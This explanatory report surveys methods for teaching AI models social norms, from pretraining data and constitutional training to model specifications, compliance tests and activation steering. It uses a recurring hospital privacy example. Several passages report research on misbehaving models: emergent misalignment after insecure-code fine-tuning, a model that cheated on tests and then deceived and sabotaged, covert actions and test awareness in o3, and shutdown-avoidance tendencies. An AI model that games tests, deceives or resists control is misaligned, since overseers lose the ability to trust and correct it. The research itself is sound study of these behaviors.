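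The effect of the documents also depended on the type of later training. In a different model, they increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in a simple invented setting, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Their results show that this kind of training can fail, but not how often it fails in commercial models.

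### Harms in place of norms

The charter's rule about sharing out work is the closest thing to a social norm in these experiments. Otherwise, the experiments mostly test whether a model refuses to help with crimes or avoids deceiving its developers. Nearly every community condemns crime and deception, so the same behavior is correct almost everywhere. None of the experiments tests whether a model can learn norms that depend on the setting, such as keeping Maria's surgery private on the ward but discussing it with her aunt in the bakery.

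The experiments give good evidence that training text can cause differences in behavior. This is harder to establish by comparing commercial models, which differ in many ways at once. But OpenAI's results suggest that the effect on a small model choosing between two written answers may not carry over to a large model performing tasks.

### Norms that last and norms that change

The best argument for teaching norms early is that people will keep training a model for other purposes. In *Safety Pretraining*, training on math problems unintentionally undid much of the ordinary model's caution. A norm that survives such training protects people like Maria, who have no say in how a hospital fine-tunes its assistant.

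But norms change, and a model that retains its early training may also retain outdated norms. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to revert to what they had learned in pretraining, an effect known as alignment elasticity. Attitudes to animals, for example, have changed over time, and people disagree about them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about compassion for animals. A company that did this to a widely used model would be taking a position on behalf of all its users, including those who disagree.

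The evidence so far does not show that early norms are hard to replace. The math experiments only test whether a norm survives unrelated training. A model that still refuses harmful requests after learning math could change quickly when trained on new rules. The charter experiment comes closest to testing deliberate change, and a small number of examples was enough to change the model's decisions. However, the model still endorsed the old charter, so the change may have been limited to the kind of decision in the examples. A better test would be to teach the same norm to some models early in training and to others late, then train them all on a new norm, count the examples each needed, and look for situations in which the old norm came back.

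The methods also differ in how easily people can change a model's norms later. Filtering can remove knowledge a model would need to follow a new norm. Tagging keeps that knowledge, but the tags reflect what a classifier labeled harmful at the time, and changing them means retraining the model. Synthetic documents are easier to revise, especially when they are added late in training. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of processing on advanced chips, while the late version only needed to train an existing model on another billion tokens.

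It therefore makes sense to use pretraining for the few prohibitions that almost all communities share and are unlikely to abandon. Developers can use midtraining or later stages for norms they expect to revise. A hospital ward's rule about absences should come even later, in instructions the hospital can change itself.

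## Experiments on fine-tuning with written norms

A hospital can state its rule about absences in one sentence: say who is covering and when the colleague returns, but never why she is away. To build that rule into a model, a developer has to change the model's weights, the stored parameters that determine how likely each next word is. Nobody knows how to write a sentence into the weights directly, so somebody first has to turn the rule into examples for the model to imitate or into scores for its answers. Training methods differ mainly in who does this and how.

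### How an example changes the weights

Suppose a developer writes down a caller's question and the answer "Maria is back on Thursday". During fine-tuning, a program checks what probability the model gave to each word of that answer. If the model gave "back" a probability of 0.2 after "Maria is", the loss for that word is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The program then works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts every weight by

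change in weight = −η × slope of the loss for that weight

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If "back" now has a probability of 0.25, the loss has fallen to about 1.39. In reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

This calculation doesn't include the rule. The model uses the same weights to answer every other question, so the change can affect those answers too. The hospital would want it to affect answers about other colleagues and other illnesses, but not answers about which nurse is covering.

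### Examples and ratings from people

In an early experiment, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose sensitive topics, such as injustice and health, and wrote down the position they wanted a model to take on each. They prepared just 80 questions with answers that reflected those positions, and fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models' answers closer to the stated positions, and an automatic scorer found them less toxic. The effect was greater in larger models.

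The examples also taught the models a writing style. The instructions for "encyclopedic" answers specified 100 to 400 words, with no first person, feelings or contractions. A sober style could lower a model's toxicity score without changing its values, so Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on neutral text of similar quality. The models trained on the stated values did better than these controls.

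*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) points out that the PALMS values came from US and international human rights law, and that the engineers, example writers and evaluators brought their own values. With only 80 examples, one writer's idea of a tactful answer can have a lot of influence.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022, needs far more human work. People write sample answers and then rank several answers that the model has written. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

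1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a discreet answer scores 2 and a gossipy one scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the discreet one about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty limits both side effects and how far the developer can steer the model. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

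In this method, the written norm appears only in the raters' instructions. If some raters think withholding news of a sick colleague is cold, the reward model learns a mixture of their views and the developer's. To change the rule about absences later, the developer has to write new instructions and collect new ratings.

### Constitutional training

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human ratings of harmfulness with a model's own judgments. The procedure has two phases, one that uses examples and one that uses scores:

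1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. The model receives a principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and writes a criticism of its answer.
3. It rewrites the answer in response to the criticism, and repeats this with other principles.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many requests, and a language model chooses the better one according to a principle.
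6. A reward model learns from these choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, and the developer uses it for reinforcement learning.

If the first answer was "Maria is recovering from surgery and is back on Thursday", a principle about the privacy of absent people should lead to a rewrite that doesn't mention the surgery. In the second phase, the same principle would favor an answer that leaves out the surgery over one that mentions it.

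Bai and colleagues found that their models were less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human ratings, and more willing to explain why they objected to a request. But too much training made the models harsh or led them to add stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

The main advantage for steering is that a developer can edit a principle and have a model produce new comparisons without hiring people to rate answers again. The weakness is that the model's interpretation of the principle becomes the norm. If the model takes "private" to include the name of the covering nurse, it will repeat that mistake in thousands of comparisons. Human raters would probably have disagreed with one another and exposed the problem.

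### Reasoning over the specification

The original version of constitutional training uses the principles to generate training data but does not teach the model their text. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method that does teach the text. The method works with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The developer gives a model a request along with the relevant part of the specification, and asks it to reason about how the rules apply. A judge model that also has the specification keeps the best results. The developer then removes the specification from the request and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answer, so the model has to recall the rules by itself. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the judge again uses the specification to score the answers.

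During reinforcement learning, the judge does not see the model's reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good might teach the model to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. Guan and colleagues reported that their method made models better at resisting attempts to get around the rules and less likely to refuse harmless requests, two aims that often conflict.

A model that can recall a rule may apply it to a case that its training examples didn't cover, such as a nurse whose infection her patients need to know about. But a model can also recall a rule without following it. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew.

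### When narrow training changes general conduct

Examples can also teach a norm that nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the security holes. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or the role of AI. Afterwards the model sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over humans, an effect Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. On eight questions selected to show the effect, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

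A control experiment helps explain why training on insecure code led to general misconduct. It kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost no general misconduct. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant, which was no longer betraying users by secretly giving them unsafe code.

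Anthropic found a similar effect in November 2025, using training closer to its ordinary practice. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning also began to deceive and to sabotage work in other settings. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but the misconduct mostly did not spread to other settings.

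PALMS depended on the same kind of generalization, since 80 answers could not have covered every sensitive question. A developer therefore cannot simply prevent it. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own records risks teaching the model whatever those records imply. If a hospital trained its assistant on transcripts in which tired staff brushed off worried relatives, the assistant might learn the hospital's procedures but also become evasive about everything else. Testing it only on procedures would not reveal the evasiveness.

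### What three specifications fix and leave open

All of these methods need somebody to decide what the norms are. Developers now publish long documents setting them out, partly because of regulation. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI must state the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. These requirements are meant to let regulators assess serious risks, so a company could comply without writing anything about everyday tact.

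Three such documents show how differently developers approach the task. The table compares Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, the October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, and Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026.

| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves to the model's judgment | What businesses and users can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | A short list of hard constraints, and a very high priority for human oversight | Most ethical questions, including how to weigh help against harm | Businesses adjust the defaults, and users adjust them further where the business allows it |
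| OpenAI's Model Spec | Top-level rules that nobody else can override, and the order of authority | The purpose behind an instruction, the use of personal information, and most matters of style | Businesses direct their own applications, and users can override many lower-level principles |
| Microsoft's draft code | "Absolute Constraints" on harm and "Human Control Requirements" | Whether the likely harm of an answer outweighs the cost of refusing | Businesses, then users, customize behavior within the fixed rules |

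All three companies rank their own document above the business's instructions, and the business's instructions above the user's. Under any of these documents, a hospital could tell its assistant not to discuss Maria's surgery, and a caller could not override that instruction.

The documents differ more in their approach to situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and describes the character it wants Claude to have. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Claude's constitution runs to 84 pages and had more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a judge and a Vatican official. Anthropic also protects users from the businesses that deploy Claude. For example, Claude should always tell users what it cannot help with, even if it isn't allowed to say why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

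OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the October version of the Model Spec similar in substance to its predecessor, with the same prohibitions at the top, and thinks the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has widened. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people want rather than obeying them to the letter, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI also added a principle about following relevant social norms.

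Some of its new examples resemble Maria's case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The message should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. In another, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she then orders a chocolate dessert, the model should ask once and accept her answer. It should not question an order of cupcakes for her child's class.

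Mowshowitz objects that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the new examples, so these examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The pregnancy example arguably has this weakness, because hardly anyone would want the news in that message. A harder case would be a colleague who asks directly whether the user is well, since silence would suggest an answer.

Microsoft's rules for its AI models put human control first. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) says models must accept correction and shutdown, stay within their authorized task and never hide their actions from auditors. A model should fail a task rather than break a rule, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports. For other requests, it should weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm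 would be. Microsoft acknowledges that some authorized organizations, such as those in national security, may need abilities that ordinary settings do not provide.

A company can change its written norms much faster than its models. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again ten weeks later. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that current models do not fully reflect the October version, but quotes no test results for it. Microsoft has not trained any model on its draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. For now, a hospital can learn from these documents how a developer wants its assistant to behave, but not how it currently behaves.

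### A stress test with conflicting principles

Even a model that had learned its specification perfectly would have trouble where two principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such conflicts by drawing 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests for which no answer could fully serve both values in a pair. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

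The researchers also wrote versions of each request in which the user clearly leaned toward one of the values. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 requests, from which they selected a varied set of about 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the selected requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and matched each model's answer to a point on that scale.

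Zhang and colleagues scored disagreement on each request by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each of the two values and taking the larger result. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 5 on a value and six score 2. More than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced differences among most of them.

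Next, they checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, then the only detailed public specification. Three models from different companies served as judges, and an answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
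| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five models give very different answers and all of them fail, the specification itself probably has a problem, because under consistent rules at least one answer should have been acceptable by chance. When they read such cases, they found contradictory principles. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the five models came from one company and may share gaps in their training. The percentages come from requests designed to cause conflict, so they do not show how often ordinary users encounter it.

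Any two judges agreed on about 70% of the answers, and they disagreed on the rest partly because they read the same wording differently. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when failure was decided by a majority of judges, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

In other cases, very different answers all passed. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a lack of detail, since the document gives a model no reason to prefer the best answer. But such gaps also let a business steer the model. If the Model Spec specified exactly how much an assistant may say about an absent colleague, the office and the bakery would have to accept the same answer. Gaps are a problem when neither the developer nor the business has decided, because the answer then depends on the particular model's tendencies. In the stress test, Claude models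 tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency.

### How often models keep to their specifications

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers for compliance with the specifications, rule by rule, using language models to write the tests and judge the answers. Anthropic's models followed their developer's document most closely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84%. OpenAI's models were better at avoiding judgmental refusals and at presenting a range of political opinions.

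*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Confidential Core AI, includes newer models. Rhodes and Singer extracted rules from Anthropic's constitution, the December 2025 version of the Model Spec and nine other documents. They tested each rule with four requests: a direct one, one set in a realistic scenario, a borderline case and one that put pressure on the model to break the rule. A version of Claude judged the answers. Rhodes and Singer counted a rule as hard if it used a word such as "must" or "shall", so their hard rules include far more than the few absolute prohibitions in each document.

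In tests against their own developers' hard rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke a rule in none of 88 answers, a Claude Sonnet model in 3 of 87, and GPT-4o in 58 of 160 (36%). GPT-4o was also reported to have failed 71% of the hard rules in the Model Spec. That figure is based on the same answers, but a rule counts as failed if any of its four requests led to a violation.

The result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about the effect of training on the Model Spec, because that version of the model was 16 months older than the document. GPT-5.5, which came out four months after the document, is a fairer test. On a matched set of direct requests and requests under pressure, it broke the hard rules in 32% of its answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o. But the two Claude models, which Anthropic did not train to follow OpenAI's document, broke the same rules in only 22% and 23% of their answers.

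Several features of the method affect these numbers. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models usually follow such rules well. Their extraction also tended to drop qualifications, so a model could fail a rule stricter than the one its developer wrote. Both features make compliance look worse than it is. A human expert would also have kept more than half of the specification passages that the selection process rejected, because developers often describe good behavior without phrasing it as a rule. This kind of test therefore covers less of a document like Anthropic's, which relies on judgment.

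The documents also differ in difficulty. Every model scored higher on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, including models from Google and Meta that had no connection with either. Once Rhodes and Singer subtracted this difference, no model had a clear advantage on its own developer's document.

GPT-4o's overall compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 lower when requests pushed it to break a rule than when they were direct, while the Claude models' scores hardly changed. The requests that apply pressure matter more for a hospital, since a caller who wants to know about Maria will not usually give up after one question.

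### What developers can learn from their own tests

Only a model's developer can run some of the most informative experiments on it, such as OpenAI's midtraining study. A developer can also test a model before anyone uses it. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of tests for the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents them as a measure of how well OpenAI's models follow the document.

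The same company writes the rules, trains the model, chooses the test cases and decides what counts as a pass. Microsoft's plans show how closely these roles can be connected. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft has divided 15 behaviors, such as transparency and support for human autonomy, into smaller traits that it can score, and that its published example conversations come from its own model. If that model handles autonomy badly, the examples may contain the same mistake. Microsoft has at least asked the public where the language is too loose to evaluate, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

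Measured violation rates also depend on which model judges the answers. Rhodes and Singer had models from Google and OpenAI rescore the answers that a Claude model had judged. On a sample, GPT-4o's rate of hard-rule violations was 35% with the Claude judge and 23% and 43% with the others. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the Claude judge showed no clear favoritism toward Claude models. A developer's claim that a new model follows the rules better than the last one is therefore more reliable than a claim that it follows them 95% of the time, provided that the same judge scored both models.

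Models may also behave differently because they recognize a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, used a form of deliberative alignment to train the reasoning model o3 against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In their tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model's reasoning also referred more often to being tested. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

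A model's statements about itself are even weaker evidence. At a Harvard event in 2026, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji recalled that an early version of ChatGPT, when asked about its implicit biases, said it was a white male, while a version from a month later said it had no bias or tried to avoid it. Yet the Harvard Gazette reports that in a 2024 study by her laboratory, language models gave different career advice when the only hint of the user's gender was a greeting such as "hi!!" or "yo", and advised users who seemed to be women to ask for $9,000 less in salary. Those models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. At the same event, Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank said he would not claim that Claude follows its constitution all the time, and Claude has departed from it in actual use.

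Compliance also does not prove that a specification steered the model. The Claude models followed OpenAI's rules better than OpenAI's own models did, presumably because the two companies want much of the same conduct. To measure steerability, a developer would have to change a rule and see whether the model's behavior changes with it. For example, it could train one copy of a model on a specification that forbids sharing a colleague's return date and another on a specification that allows it, then check whether the copies differ only in how they handle return dates.

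## Experiments on prompts and internal activations

A hospital can usually tell a finished model which norms to follow only through the system prompt. People who run a model on their own computers can also change its activations, the internal numbers that the model computes for each word it reads or writes. Neither method changes the model's weights, so people can undo both at any time.

### How far a prompt moves a model

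In an early test at IBM, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues put short principles such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean" into a model's system prompt (*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, 2024). They then showed the model other statements and asked whether it would say them. A model steered toward conscientiousness should reject a statement in favor of haphazard work.

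They measured the effect of k principles with a steerability index:

index = (W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)) / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p describes the model's answers without any principles, and pₖ its answers with k of them. p⁺ is what the result would be if every answer fitted the trait, and p⁻ if every answer opposed it. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to change, and by how much, to turn one set into another. A second index measures steering away from the trait by swapping p⁺ and p⁻.

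Suppose an assistant gives discreet answers 60% of the time without principles, 80% of the time with five principles in favor of discretion, and 10% of the time with five against it. If W is the difference between two percentages, the index toward discretion is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the index away from it is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A negative index would mean that the principles moved the model in the wrong direction.

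Among the six open models tested, the more advanced ones generally moved further and needed fewer principles. But many models leaned one way before any steering, and many moved more easily away from a trait than toward it. For example, several were easier to steer against utilitarianism than toward it. The formula may cause part of this asymmetry, because a model that starts at 60% can gain at most 0.4 in one direction and 0.6 in the other.

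These models are now old, and the test relies on models' descriptions of themselves. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model kept endorsing a rule while breaking it. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no answers only approximate how a model behaves when it writes freely.

### Naming a community, showing examples or stating the rule

A prompt can state the relevant rule, give examples of how a community's members respond, or just name the community and leave the model to infer the norms. Two benchmarks show how much difference this choice makes.

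*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He et al., 2025) uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who do not want children. GPT-4o was given comments from both communities on a shared topic, without the communities' names, and wrote questions with the answers that each community would give. This produced 5,552 multiple-choice questions. A model's score was how often it picked the answer that GPT-4o had assigned to the community in question.

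Thirteen models received five kinds of prompt: no context, 12 examples on other topics, the community's name, 12 examples on the same topic, and the name with the same-topic examples. Nearly all the models did better with examples on the same topic than with no context or unrelated examples. Adding the name often helped further. The two Claude models did best with the name alone, perhaps because they had already learned about these communities in training. Larger models within a family generally scored higher, but DeepSeek-V3, which is very large, did poorly with every kind of prompt.

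The best models reached about 65%. Most did well on diet and religion, where the communities have clearly stated positions, and worse on music and technology. When given examples about abortion, one model scored 81% on that topic and another scored 28%. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on the examples. This generally worked less well than putting the examples in the prompt, although small models gained more from fine-tuning.

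*STEER-BENCH* gives human accuracy as 81%, but that figure seems to come from a different statistic. Four people familiar with Reddit checked a sample, and their combined judgment agreed with GPT-4o's labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.815. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. If two answers are equally likely, a kappa of 0.815 means about 91% agreement. The checkers also chose between only two answers, while the benchmark's illustration has at least three. The comparison between 65% and 81% is therefore unreliable and could understate or overstate the gap.

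The benchmark also mostly tests opinions. A model may correctly predict what vegans think of a meat-heavy diet but not how they expect a guest to behave at dinner.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing conduct. It used 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, which GPT-4 wrote using material from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. A model had to say whether the character in each story behaved acceptably, answering yes, no, or neutral if the etiquette rule had no bearing on the story. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show that he enjoyed the meal. Under the rule given for Egypt, a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance, so the correct answer is no.

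| What the prompt contained | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 51–56% | Not measured |
| The country and a general value, such as respect for the host | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The exact rule | 87.6% (GPT-4), 81.8% (the next best) | 95.6% |

The human figure for the exact rule comes from two graduate students who judged 480 stories. For the other human figure, students from India, China and South Korea judged only 12 stories from their own country. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories.

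Stating the rule clearly helped most, which is encouraging for a hospital that can state its own rules. But even with the rule in the prompt, the best models recognized only 42% of the neutral stories, while people recognized 98%. In one neutral story, a character shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule is that guests may compliment food they don't like. A model that connects the two could also apply the rule about Maria's absence to a caller who only wants to know where to park.

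When Rao and colleagues gave models only the country and a general value, the better models did best on English-speaking countries and worse on those in the group labeled African-Islamic. Larger models and better training raised scores but also widened this gap. The models also had particular trouble with gifts, where customs can depend on number, color and wrapping.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) uses the same stories to study whether several small models can fill gaps in one another's knowledge of customs. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably apply a stated rule more accurately, but they still do not apply it every time, as Rhodes and Singer found with GPT-5.5.

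### When the form of the question changes the result

Researchers often measure a model's cultural alignment by giving it survey questions written for people and comparing its answers with those from different countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this practice. The first is that a model's cultural alignment stays the same however researchers ask the questions. The second is that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The third is that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

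None of the assumptions held up well. Results changed considerably with the question's format, agreement on some cultural dimensions did not carry over to others, and models responded erratically to prompts that assigned them a cultural perspective. Suppose a model's answers look Japanese when 1 means "strongly agree" and Swedish when 1 means "strongly disagree". A researcher who tried only one version would report a cultural leaning that came from the questionnaire's layout.

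This criticism applies most directly to attitude surveys. *NormAd* is probably less vulnerable because a story with a stated rule has a more definite answer, although it also uses a fixed format. Khan and colleagues call for systematic robustness checks. To run one, the hospital would give its assistant the same call about Maria in many different wordings, then repeat this with a different rule in the prompt. If the wording changes the answers as much as the rule does, the hospital cannot conclude that its rule is steering the model.

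### Whether post-training makes a model easier to steer

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether post-training helps. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compared versions of the Qwen3 models in 76 scenarios. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals might pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Each scenario ended with a short instruction that either encouraged the model to put uninterrupted completion of its task first or required it to be transparent and accept human control. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer showed the behavior being tested.

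| Qwen3 version | Encouraging instruction | Restraining instruction | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 4B, trained to reason | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B, pretrained only | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 30B, trained to reason | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

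Post-training greatly increased the effect of the instructions at both sizes. Under the restraining instruction, the larger post-trained models also showed less of the behavior than the smaller ones, so there was no sign that more capable models are harder to control. But the percentages are consistent with 71 scored answers, in which case 2.8% would be only two answers, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. Some of the restraint also came from refusals. The 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model refused in 19.7% of cases under the restraining instruction.

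*Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, reaches a less favorable conclusion about post-training. The team, which had earlier defined steerable pluralism, gave models examples from one source, such as one person's preferences or an unusual distribution of numbers, and had them predict more data from that source. Post-training helped models use knowledge they already had, but weakened their ability to pick up a pattern that conflicted with their usual behavior. The team also developed a further training method, using data from many such sources, that often restored or improved this ability.

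The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Hoscilowicz gave models explicit instructions and measured how much their behavior differed between two opposite ones. Sorensen and colleagues had models infer the target from examples and measured how closely they matched it. A hospital that writes "never say why a colleague is away" relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which post-training improves. A bakery that pastes in 20 old messages and expects the assistant to pick up the family's manner relies on its ability to infer from examples.

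Many social norms are like the bakery's in that people follow them without ever having put them into words. *STEER-BENCH* shows that post-trained models can still learn from examples, but it does not include their pretrained versions, so it cannot show whether post-training reduced that ability. A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training, giving each version one norm, first as a rule and then as a set of examples.

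### Building a steering vector

Activation steering works without stating the norm in words. It depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept, such as politeness or truthfulness, approximately as a direction in the space of its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early sign of this from 2017, when researchers changed the sentiment of a model's text by fixing the value of a single internal unit.

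The most common method is contrastive activation addition, one of several that IBM's researchers have collected in a public toolkit. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, describe how it works:

1. Someone collects pairs of replies to the same prompts, one showing the desired behavior and one showing the opposite.
2. The model reads each reply, and a program records its activations at one layer, usually at the last word.
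3. The program subtracts the activations for the undesired reply from those for the desired one, and averages the differences over all pairs. The result is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes a new answer, the program multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at that layer for every word.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) for discreet replies about Maria and (1, 2) for gossipy ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). If the model's activations are (2, 2) at some point in a new answer, steering with a strength of 0.5 changes them to (3, 1.5). A negative strength would push the model toward gossip.

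In the toolkit's example, a researcher tells Llama 2 7B Chat her opinion about her field and asks whether it agrees with a related claim. Without steering, the model agrees with her. After the program subtracts a sycophancy vector, the model says that it has no personal opinions and that experts have not reached a consensus. Miehling and colleagues call this response more balanced, and it is, but the model also no longer chooses between the two answers it was offered.

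In its basic form, the method adds the same vector no matter who is asking. To follow a norm that depends on the caller, the program would need a gate to decide when to apply the vector. Without a gate, a vector for discretion might work well for strangers who phone the ward but make the assistant unhelpful to the nurse taking over Maria's patients.

### Average slopes and cases that move the wrong way

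To measure how well a vector works, researchers often give the model a choice between two answers, one of which shows the desired behavior. The model assigns each answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a measure from earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues. They first calculate

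m = logit of the desired answer − logit of the other answer

and average it over all the test questions. They repeat this at several strengths and fit a straight line through the results. The slope of the line is the steerability.

If the average m is −0.5 at a steering strength of −1, 0.5 with no steering and 1.5 at a strength of 1, the slope is 1. For a single question with these values, the probability of the desired answer would rise from 38% to 62% and then to 82%.

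Steering can fail on some questions even when the average slope is positive. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and half have a slope of −1, the average is 1, but steering makes the model worse on half of them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) reports earlier findings that steering helps on average for many behaviors but has a negligible or opposite effect on some questions. Some behaviors barely respond to steering.

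Whole methods can also fail on a particular model. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested each method at one strength fixed in advance, as a business would probably have to do. On questions about hallucination, or making things up, Llama 2 7B Chat gave the desired answer 58% of the time without steering. Contrastive activation addition raised this to 84%, but two methods that build the vector differently lowered it to 28%. On the same questions, no method changed the score of Qwen 2.5 7B by more than 4 points.

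Braun used 36 sets of questions to study why steering vectors sometimes fail. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired replies pointed in similar directions and the two groups of replies were clearly separated along the steering vector. He concludes that vectors fail when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behavior.

Bhattarai and Alhanai turned this into a test to run before steering. They calculate a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. The vector (2, −1) has a squared length of 5, so if the activations for discreet and gossipy replies have a combined variance of 5, the ratio is 1. If the replies vary so much in topic and style that the variance is 20, the ratio is 0.25, and the vector is less likely to work.

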